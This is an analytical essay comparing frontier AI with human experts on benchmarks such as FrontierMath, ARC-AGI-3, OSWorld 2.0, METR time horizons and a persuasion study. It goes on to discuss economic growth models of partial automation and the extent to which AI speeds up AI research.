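Mathematics is one of AI's strongest areas. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult problems from Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best AI scored about 5% on its 50 problems. In September 2026 the technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. Probably no single mathematician knows enough fields to match that score. But the test includes only problems that somebody had already solved, and a specialist might still beat the model on unsolved ones.

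Olympiad scores can be used to compare AI with people, but only with secondary-school students. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that the best language models had already scored well enough for gold medals at the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. About one contestant in twelve wins gold in mathematics, so a gold-medal score doesn't show that AI beats the best student.

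Persuasion offers a much better comparison with human champions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after chatting by text with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes. The strongest human group was 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policy positions, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

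Averages could hide a few people who were better than the AI, so the researchers also estimated the effect of each persuader in the first two experiments. The highest of the 318 estimates, which covered 275 people, was four points below the AI's. This method pulls extreme results towards the average. Without that adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 that chance alone would produce.

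In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, and still trailed it by 4.1 points. They matched only a version that had to write as briefly and slowly as a person. In the first experiment, the AI had averaged 294 words a reply, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. The AI's win still stands, because full AGI doesn't require an AI to win without using its speed. But the effect of the handicap suggests that the AI won by supplying more information, an advantage that might shrink in a phone call or a meeting. The experiments didn't test persuasion by voice, which is how many of the best human persuaders work.

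In the final experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. This is weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, although giving to charity is only mildly against the donor's interests.

### Unfamiliar problems and office work

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, requires a model to take a long series of actions in an environment it has never seen. People can solve every environment. According to the foundation's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. In September 2026 the foundation gave GPT-6 Astra two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

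The two scores came from different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the test. The lower score came from a standard harness that treats every company's models alike, and the foundation relies on it for comparisons. The higher score was obtained with OpenAI's own features for managing context, the information a model can consult as it works. A model that loses track of what it has tried will repeat its mistakes, so keeping better track of past attempts could plausibly explain much of the 37-point difference.

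The higher score seems fairer for judging full AGI, since people also bring their own memories to the test. But the same system would have to attempt every other task without a new harness for each. Even a score of 99.9% doesn't show how the model compares with the best human player.

AI performance on office work can depend heavily on the length of the task. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use whose short tasks rarely involve more than two applications. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. To claim an expense in one task, the agent has to find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, react to a message that arrives partway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Opus 4.8 had the best results but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks.

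The human standard here is a capable computer user rather than the best one. Two people independently completed each task during checking, and the designers removed any task that remained infeasible. Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available marks, which come from about 27 checkpoints per task. If it had an independent 54.8% chance of passing each checkpoint, it would complete a whole task about once in 13 million attempts. Its successes must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks, which it did perfectly or almost perfectly, while it did much worse on others.

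The agents were usually competent at clicking and coding. They failed because they forgot constraints, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. They spent less than 7% of their budget on finding and repairing their own errors. The agents often struggled with tasks that people found easy.

These results predate GPT-6 Astra, and a different harness could also change them. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, lets an agent run typed commands on the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, while most official baselines can use only the graphical interface.

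### How long a task AI can finish

The AI Futures Project relies on time horizons, which METR calculates by fitting a curve for an AI's chance of success against the time each task takes a human expert (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the AI will succeed half the time. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

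Even odds are not enough for most jobs. METR's curve has the form

P(h) = 1 / (1 + (h/H)^b),

where h is the length of the task, H is the 50% horizon and b controls how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Suppose that H is 12 hours and that the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks one-fifth as long. The curve then gives these lengths:

| Chance of success | Length of task |
|---|---|
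| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 95% | 24 minutes |
| 99% | 3.5 minutes |

With these illustrative numbers, a model can have a horizon of more than a working day and still be unreliable on short tasks. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that 50% success does not measure reliability, and points out that the tasks all come from software development.

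The longest horizons are also the least certain. By January 2026, METR (2026) had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) found that the model's horizon fell by 40% when METR excluded publicly available tasks. It also estimated that correcting errors in the human times might reduce the leading models' horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range of 0 to 60%.

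Some doublings of an AI's time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AIs than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The advance from GPT-4 to o1 was mostly within that easier range, so it may have made progress look faster than it was.

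METR's original tasks also left out much of what makes real projects hard. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin notes that a computer could score every task, no task involved other agents, and few penalized mistakes or required careful use of scarce resources. He goes too far in concluding that the results are almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, since completing a long programming task is a valuable ability. But long projects usually involve other people and mistakes with serious consequences, and Todd found AI weakest at long projects in early 2026.

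Data from real work support the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that the length of task AI completes with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company hasn't released figures as detailed, so the finding may not hold across the industry.

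### Ten abilities and one score

A broader way to compare AI with people is to start from human abilities. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using the literature on human intelligence tests. Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception, relying on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of statistical analysis of such tests. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten abilities they use to a list of sixteen in that tradition, with six physical or sensory ones removed.

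Each ability is worth 10 points, divided among narrower skills. General knowledge, for example, is split into common sense, science, social science, history and culture, worth 2 points each. A total of 100 means the AI matches a well-educated adult who is highly proficient in every area tested.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
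| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores are mostly out of date, since several generations of models have followed GPT-5. Hendrycks and colleagues list no other scores on the project's website. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, but strongly doubted it would get full marks on every ability.

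The total can hide a complete failure. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% with nothing for memory storage, and would then have a kind of amnesia. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes stricter averages in which a strong ability makes up less for a weak one. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean is

M_p = [(s₁^p + … + sₙ^p)/n]^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give low scores more weight, and as p approaches minus infinity, only the lowest score counts. Fourati averages the results for values of p from −1 to 1. From almost the same ability scores, he gets 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

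The stricter measure shows a gap more clearly, but its exact value is somewhat arbitrary. When p is zero or negative, a single zero score would make the mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number. With p at zero and the table's scores as percentages, GPT-5 gets about 10% if that number is a millionth of a percentage point, and about 39% if it is one percentage point. Full AGI corresponds to the limit where only the lowest score counts, and GPT-5's lowest score was zero.

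Models scored zero on memory storage because developers freeze their internal settings after training, so they can't permanently learn from their work. Users compensate by giving them long documents or notes to consult, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard that as an inefficient workaround that doesn't scale to tasks needing days or weeks of accumulated context. Khoja and Hiscott think memory storage is the only remaining gap that needs a breakthrough, about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024.

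They expect ordinary research to fix the visual gaps. On part of a test of spatial reasoning called SPACE, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025. The human average was 88.9%. On a visual IQ test, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given written descriptions of the puzzles instead of images, which suggests that they had trouble seeing the puzzles rather than reasoning about them. But on a test of judging whether events in a video were physically plausible, the best models were only slightly better than chance.

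### Whether the weakest abilities are catching up

In April 2025 the business professor Ethan Mollick described the leading models as "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). If AI is becoming less jagged, its weakest abilities must be improving faster than its strongest.

GPT-4 scored zero on four of the ten abilities. GPT-5 scored 4, 6 and 7 on three of these, while general knowledge, GPT-4's best ability, rose by only one point, so most of the weakest abilities were catching up. But GPT-5 still scored zero on the fourth, and speed and memory retrieval didn't improve either. Overall, the standard deviation of the ten scores rose slightly, from 2.7 points to 3.1. The real spread may have grown more, because the scale stops at 10 and doesn't measure mathematical ability beyond that of an educated adult.

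AI's rapid progress on new benchmarks is more recent evidence for convergence. On ARC-AGI-3, the best verified score under the standard harness rose from below 1% to 62.7% within about six months of the test's release. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tests teamwork, which METR's original tasks left out. The best score on its test rises from 19.1 for a model released in August 2025 to 82.2 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026. Most of the 18 models tested date from September or October 2026, so this is a rough guide to the trend. The score is on the test's own scale and doesn't show whether Argon is a better teammate than a good human colleague.

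People keep finding new weaknesses in AI models, however, and METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes some of them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker where the work required judgement. The models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

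Neither kind of evidence is an unbiased sample of cognitive tasks. People who design benchmarks look for things that current models can't do, so a new test will nearly always reveal a weakness. Developers then work on whatever the popular tests measure, so scores on those tests will probably rise faster than general ability. If both happen, models could keep failing new benchmarks and then scoring well on them within a year, whether or not AI's abilities were becoming more even across tasks.

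METR's results fit Toner's point that AI improves fastest where developers can check the answers. But checkable answers don't guarantee success. Agents still fail at most of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, even though a computer can check most of the results.

Many of AI's weak abilities have been catching up quickly, but the evidence doesn't show that the weakest one has. A fairer test would score each new model on every ability in a broad list fixed in advance, using a scale that extends beyond the best human performance. Burnell and colleagues propose a framework of this kind and say that measurement of progress towards AGI still lacks empirical grounding.

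### What the tests leave out

No benchmark described here compares AI with the best living person on a project lasting months. For most specialised jobs, nobody has identified the best human or tested that person. The benchmarks also provide little evidence about performance on work whose quality becomes clear only years later, such as choosing a research programme or founding a company.

Learning on the job may be the hardest of these to measure. Todd pointed out in early 2026 that leading models couldn't beat children at Pokémon, a game that takes days, and that their memory of recent experience lasted about a week. A fair comparison with the best human at a job would give the AI months to learn it from colleagues and its own mistakes, but if the test took a year, the developer would probably have replaced the model by the time it ended.

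## Whether the tasks AI cannot do hold back economic growth

AI could do most of the economy's work and still be bad at some tasks, such as running long projects. Economists ask how much the other 10% of tasks would limit output if AI did 90% almost for free. A builder with instant plans and free bricks still can't finish more houses than the electricians can wire. But the limit may be high, because people who used to draw plans or make bricks can train as electricians.

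In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks this issue largely explains why economists expect so much less growth from AI than AI researchers do. Economists treat the tasks AI cannot do as bottlenecks, or "weak links", that seriously constrain growth. If they are right, transformative AI may not arrive until AI can do nearly everything.

### A model of output with many tasks

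Economists usually study the question with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (Σ aᵢ xᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output and xᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, both scaled so that today's level is 1. The weight aᵢ is task i's share of today's spending, and the weights sum to 1. The elasticity σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0.5 and the price of one task rises 10% relative to another, buyers use only about 5% less of it relative to the other. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even if some tasks are done in unlimited amounts.

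With σ at 0.5, the formula simplifies to Y = 1/Σ(aᵢ/xᵢ). Suppose people do all the work today, and AI then does an unlimited amount of the tasks that make up 90% of spending, so those tasks drop out of the sum. If the workers in the remaining tasks carry on as before, output rises to 1/0.1, or 10 times its starting level. If all the displaced workers move into the remaining tasks and do them equally well, ten times as many people do that work, and output rises to 1/(0.1/10), or 100 times its starting level.

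AI can't produce unlimited output, because it needs chips and electricity. If it raises output tenfold in the 90% of tasks it can do, and workers stay in their current tasks, total output rises to 1/(0.9/10 + 0.1), or about 5.3 times its original level. If AI supplies that tenfold increase by itself and all the workers move to the other 10% of tasks, output in every task grows tenfold, and so does total output.

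| Elasticity σ | 90% unlimited, workers stay | 90% unlimited, workers move | 90% multiplied by ten, workers stay | 90% multiplied by ten, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times | 2.6 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 0.7 | 215 times | 2,150 times | 7.0 times | 10 times |

The elasticity of substitution between tasks has a very large effect on output if AI's output is unlimited, but no effect if every task grows by the same factor. In the unlimited case, moving displaced workers to the tasks AI cannot do multiplies output by another ten, whatever the elasticity. Assuming that these workers stay idle can therefore lower a forecast as much as assuming a very low elasticity.

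In the model, cheap AI work might also look less important as it spreads. If AI raises the output of automated tasks tenfold and workers don't change tasks, the share of spending on automated tasks falls from 90% to about 47%, because their prices fall by a larger factor than purchases rise. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy.

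### A single rise and lasting acceleration

The table's figures are all changes in the level of output. Spread over 20 years, a tenfold rise is about 12% growth a year and a hundredfold rise about 26%. Both are below the 32% a year used here as the threshold for transformative growth. A hundredfold rise would reach that rate if it happened within about 17 years, and a tenfold rise within about eight. After the rise, growth would fall back to the pace at which people and machines got better at the remaining tasks.

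So a cap on output doesn't rule out transformative AI. What matters is how far output can rise before it nears the cap, and how quickly. Suppose AI is unlimited at the tasks it can do, workers always move to the rest, and each year AI takes over a share r of the tasks that people still do. Output then grows each year by

(1 − r)^(−1/(1−σ)) − 1.

For growth of 32%, AI would have to take over about 18% of the remaining human tasks every year if σ is 0.3, 13% if it is 0.5, and 8% if it is 0.7. These rates are far above any in the historical record. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means they took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks a year.

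An economy can evidently automate most of its tasks without transformative growth if it does so slowly. If a forecaster predicts that AI will do 90% of tasks, we therefore also need to know how quickly it will reach that share.

### Automation and growth in the economists' models

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process at least 200 years old. In their model, capital does the automated tasks, labour does the rest, and tasks are poor substitutes for one another (the elasticity of substitution is below 1). In one simulation, machines take over a constant share of the remaining tasks every year. The economy approaches full automation, but growth settles at a steady rate and labour still earns about two-thirds of income, because the few tasks left to people are essential and expensive.

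They find that research has a similar limit. If AI automates some research tasks and then stops, output ends up higher, but growth usually doesn't increase permanently. If AI keeps automating a share of the remaining tasks, growth stays higher. If machines can do every research task, and new ideas don't become harder to find as knowledge accumulates, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite in a finite time, even if people still produce all the goods and services.

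Automating only part of research isn't enough for such an explosion when the elasticity, σ, is below 1. But if σ is exactly 1, growth can explode when machines do only about half of the tasks in production and half of those in research, given suitable values for the other parameters. Transformative AI requires far less than an explosion. Growth of 32% a year for two decades would meet the definition even if it then slowed, so partly automated research might transform the economy without causing an explosion.

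Jones and Tonetti extend this approach by letting both machines and people get better at their tasks over time, and by having firms switch a task to machines when that becomes cheaper. Switching adds nothing to productivity at first, because the two options cost the same at that moment. The gain comes later, because machines have been improving at least three percentage points a year faster than people. They estimate that if automation in American business had stopped in 1950, 87% of the growth since then in total factor productivity (output per unit of capital and labour combined) would not have happened.

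They then simulate the future under two assumptions about machines:

- If machines keep improving as they have across private business, average income in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend.
- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

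In the slower case, the economy looks the same for about 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or can never do 3% of them. Over that period, the slow pace at which machines take over the other tasks holds growth down. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes more generally that growth will accelerate only once AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) stresses that Jones expects AI's abilities to keep growing very quickly, so his caution doesn't rest on doubts about the technology.

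The weakest assumption in these simulations is how fast machines take over tasks. Even in the fast case, they at first take over about 4% of the remaining human tasks a year. If AI instead took over half of those tasks within ten years, the formula above gives growth of about 10% a year with σ at 0.3 and about 15% with σ at 0.5. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because it expects automation to happen earlier than Jones is willing to consider. With σ at 0.3, that would require AI to take over about 17% of the remaining tasks a year, ten times the historical rate. That rate is not absurd for cognitive work if AI keeps improving as it has, but it is hard to believe for construction or nursing.

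AI could change the world profoundly without automating most of its work, even if total growth stays slow. Coey (2025) points out that cost disease can hold back total growth while AI radically transforms broad sectors and greatly raises living standards. Jones adds that if an economy is only as strong as its weakest link, someone could do enormous harm by using AI to damage one link, such as the financial system.

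### Which tasks growth can do without

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, drops the assumption made so far that every task is equally essential, and divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work that must expand, or else become ever more valuable, if output is to grow without limit. His examples include producing energy, growing food, advancing science and maintaining infrastructure. Supplementary work is work the economy can keep growing without, and he suggests it might include literature, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges.

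This makes the idea of a sufficient task set precise. AI that could do all the bottleneck work could sustain growth even if it could not write a great novel, and so fell short of full AGI. Restrepo, however, assumes that computers can eventually do *all* valuable work, including physical work through machines they control, and that each task takes a finite amount of computing power. His AGI is therefore broader than full AGI as defined here. He proves that, if this assumption holds and computing power keeps growing without limit, the economy eventually automates every bottleneck, and output then grows at the same rate as computing power.

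If AI also does the research, output grows at

g_Y = g_Q (1 + 1/b),

where g_Q is the growth rate of computing power and b measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With b at 1, computing power growing at 16% a year would be enough for output to grow at 32%. Restrepo gets no explosion, because he takes the growth of computing power as given. An economy that used its extra output to build chips and power stations faster could do better than that.

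Whether AGI arrives before or after its economic effects depends on what is scarce during the transition. If algorithms are scarce and computing power is plentiful, firms automate each task as soon as an AI can do it, and wages in the affected jobs may drop suddenly. If computing power is scarce, AI may be able to do a task for years before it is worth using. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers could perform about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain 10^16 to 10^18. If an AI worker needed as much computing power as a brain, all the world's computers could replace only 1,000 to 100,000 people. The estimate for the world's computers dates from 2023, and nobody knows how much computing power an AI needs to do a person's job. Still, scarce computing power is one reason full AGI might at first be too expensive to change much.

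### How long partial automation lasts

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, modelled the period between partial and full automation in his 2023 report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. The period starts when AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it can automate 100%. In the model, AI can do more tasks as effective compute increases. Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. As AI does more tasks, investors spend more on chips, and AI starts to do some of the research that improves chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster.

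The key assumption is that getting from 20% to 100% takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute, which was Davidson's central guess. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, that increase would take four years. If AI's help raised the growth to twentyfold a year, it would take about three, which is close to his median estimate.

His model allows for bottlenecks, since tasks that AI can't yet do hold back both research and output. But these bottlenecks don't last long, because effective compute soon grows enough to automate the hard tasks as well as the easy ones. There is therefore little time for partial automation to transform the economy by itself. The model puts three years between the 20% mark and the point where AI can do every cognitive task, at least to a professional's standard. If adoption lagged by even three years, AI would reach that second point before its early effects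 had fully arrived. A much larger gap in effective compute between the two points would make transformative AI more likely to come first. If the hardest tasks need a new method and not just more computation, effective compute may be the wrong thing to measure.

Epoch AI built a similar simulator, described in *GATE* (2025). In it, the computation used in training determines which tasks AI can do, and the computation available for running the models determines how many "digital workers" do them. The economy then reinvests part of the extra output in chips, factories and research. Building too fast is expensive, and users can add a resource in fixed supply, such as land.

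The simulator's forecast depends on the elasticity, the computation that full automation requires and the cost of fast investment, all of which users choose. With some choices, growth accelerates while people still do part of the work, because higher output leads to more AI, which raises output further. Users also choose whether displaced workers all move smoothly to the remaining tasks or leave the labour force for good. The same choice explains the difference between the hundredfold and tenfold rises in the worked example.

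In the basic version of *GATE*, a planner invests with perfect knowledge of how AI will develop, which no real investor has. An optional setting adds uncertainty, which can slow investment. *GATE* also puts all tasks on one scale of difficulty and doesn't distinguish cognitive from manual work, so an economy in which AI does 90% of the tasks has automated much of its manual work too. This second simplification matters more for whether transformative AI will arrive before AGI.

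### Physical work

Full AGI, as defined here, does not cover physical work. Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if AI did all cognitive work in unlimited amounts. They assume that wages make up two-thirds of the economy and that half of wages pay for cognitive work. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, output rises by 50%. If σ is 0.3, the value they prefer, output rises by just under a fifth.

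This calculation assumes that everyone else stays in their current job. The table below extends it, assuming that cognitive workers, manual workers and capital (machines, buildings and land) each account for a third of the economy, and that there are as many cognitive workers as manual ones. Each row adds to the one before it.

| What changes | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
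| AI does 90% of cognitive work, without limit | 1.17 times | 1.43 times |
| AI does all cognitive work, without limit | 1.19 times | 1.5 times |
| Displaced workers move into manual jobs | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| AI guidance doubles what each manual worker does | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| The stock of capital also doubles | 3 times | 4 times |

None of these increases is close to a transformation. Ten years of transformative growth would make the economy 16 times as large, and even the fourfold increase, spread over ten years, is only about 15% a year. The table also shows that while physical work remains the bottleneck, going from automating 90% of cognitive work to automating all of it raises output by at most 5%. On this account, full AGI could arrive without transforming the economy.

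The main reply is that cognitive work includes working out how to do physical work better. Aghion and colleagues write that if physical tasks are essential, a superintelligence may have modest effects on production itself, but that if it can speed up innovation in physical tasks, productivity in those tasks can explode as well.

AI could begin by directing people who do manual work. Someone with a camera and an earpiece could repair a boiler under instruction from a system with information on every type of boiler, and a former accountant could become useful on a building site much sooner than without such guidance. This would ease skill shortages, but each person could still do only a limited amount of physical work. In the same simple model with σ at 0.5, even unlimited manual labour only triples output if the capital stock stays fixed.

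Robots could remove that limit because they are both labour and capital. If robots and automated factories could double their own numbers every two and a half years, output could keep growing at the transformative rate for as long as materials, energy and land allowed. To start this process, AI would have to be good at mechanical design, manufacturing and controlling robots, but it would not have to match the best human at every cognitive task.

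Aghion and colleagues object that laws of nature may stop even a superintelligence from improving some essential tasks. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, whereas power stations have become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits how efficient they can get. But an automated industry can still build more power stations, even if it can't make each one much more efficient. The objection is stronger against infinite growth than against growth of 32% a year for a couple of decades.

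If a lack of capable robots is holding back growth, whether AGI or transformative AI arrives first depends on how fast robotics advances relative to cognitive AI. If it takes full AGI to design the robots, AGI would come first, and transformative AI would follow years later, once the robots had been built in large numbers. If developers make capable robots while AI still trails the best people at some cognitive tasks, transformative AI could come first.

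### How well economists know the numbers

The elasticity between tasks has the most published evidence behind it, but that evidence is indirect. Jones and Tonetti cite an analysis of many earlier studies that supports an average of about 0.3, and more recent estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These all measure how easily capital replaces labour, including when firms hand tasks over to machines. The elasticity between fixed tasks should be lower, so Jones and Tonetti treat the estimates as an upper limit and use 0.3.

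They also point to what firms spend on computers. Computing power has become far more plentiful, but the share of business income that pays for it fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. This fits an elasticity below 1, since firms would otherwise have bought so much more computing that its share rose. It is weaker evidence for the exact value, which can matter a great deal. In the worked example, moving from 0.3 to 0.7 changes the result of unlimited AI with workers in place from 2.7 times to 215 times.

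The estimates also come from ordinary changes in prices and wages, and nobody has observed an economy in which most tasks became nearly free. Over a few decades, firms might redesign products to need less of whatever is scarce, as builders do when they replace skilled carpentry with prefabricated parts. That would make the long-run elasticity higher than the estimates. But a few tasks with no substitute could matter more than an average over the whole economy suggests.

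The historical speed of automation is even less certain. Jones and Tonetti estimated it by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over, a measurement they call "heroic". When they halve the resulting rate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, so their estimate of how much growth came from automation is fragile. The past rate is also a poor guide to how fast AI will take over tasks, which matters at least as much as the elasticity.

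There is even less evidence about how many displaced office workers would move into manual jobs, or how quickly automated factories could copy themselves. Past recessions and plant closures displaced far fewer people than AI might, and no factory yet makes all its own machines, robots and chips.

Some of this will become measurable as AI spreads. For example, if the amount of AI-written software rises a hundredfold while its share of total spending falls, that would be evidence for weak links. If its share rises because people keep finding new uses for it, the elasticity for that kind of work is probably above 1, and the tasks AI can't do would hold growth back less than Jones and Tonetti expect.

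## Whether AI short of full AGI can speed up research

Research can ease the bottlenecks that economists describe, because better machines and methods let people do more of the work that AI can't. If AI with obvious gaps in its abilities could make research much faster, the transformation might begin long before full AGI. But a lot of the research that AI now helps with is research on AI, and speeding that up brings full AGI closer too.

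Whether transformative AI or full AGI comes first therefore depends on which research speeds up. In the earlier example, AI can do every task in a sufficient set by 2030 and matches the best human at the last cognitive task in 2036. Adoption takes four years, so the transformation comes in 2034, two years before full AGI. If AI doubles the pace of AI research from 2030, the last six years of progress take three, and full AGI arrives in 2033, a year before the transformation. Doubling the pace of robotics and energy research instead could bring the transformation forward and leave full AGI in 2036.

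### Faster researchers and faster progress

Greenblatt measures AI's help in terms of labour. A fivefold speed-up, in his sense, is as useful to an AI company as having its employees work five times faster. Progress speeds up by less than that, because researchers have to wait for experiments, which need computing power.

Take a project that lasts ten weeks. Researchers spend six weeks designing it, writing code and analysing results, and for the other four they wait while chips run the experiments. If AI makes the researchers s times faster, the project takes

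6/s + 4 weeks.

If s is 5, a project takes 5.2 weeks, so projects finish about 1.9 times as fast. Even infinitely fast researchers would need four weeks, so the speed-up could never exceed 2.5 times. Even these speed-ups assume that the company has spare chips for the extra experiments.

AI also improves because companies train it with more computing power, which faster researchers don't directly provide. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, and that the computation used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year. The table combines these figures with the ten-week project, assuming algorithms improve in step with finished projects.

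| | Normal researchers | Researchers five times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one project | 10 weeks | 5.2 weeks |
| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 3 times | 8.3 times |
| Yearly gain from more computation | 4.5 times | 4.5 times |
| Yearly gain in effective compute | 13.5 times | 37 times |

These gains compound, so progress speeds up by a factor of ln 37 / ln 13.5, or about 1.4. Researchers who work five times faster would make a year's worth of AI progress in a little under nine months.

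### What the developers report

Most figures on AI's role in AI research come from AI companies, and outsiders can check few of the figures. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says the company has not reached that point.

In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude either leads or collaborates on more than 90% of the work, where collaborating means doing large chunks under close direction. It does not work fully autonomously in any area. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*,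 Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages. The company rated the work with its own models.

The index measures who does the work, which is hard to convert into a speedup. If Claude cut the staff's time on the 26% by nine-tenths and saved them nothing elsewhere, they would do about 1.3 times as much work. They presumably save time on the collaborative work too, but the index doesn't measure how much.

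People are already slowing the agents down. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports on an internal Anthropic study, released in October, which found that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising AI took up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn. Anthropic had earlier noticed a similar problem with code, where human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company called this a case of Amdahl's law, the rule that limits the ten-week project: once one part of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining part sets the pace.

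OpenAI claims to have built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Over the previous six months, however, even in successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had stepped in at least once more than half the time. Agents did very little high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI notes that it also had far more computing power. It expects overall progress to lag behind these measures, and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

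### How much faster AI progress has become

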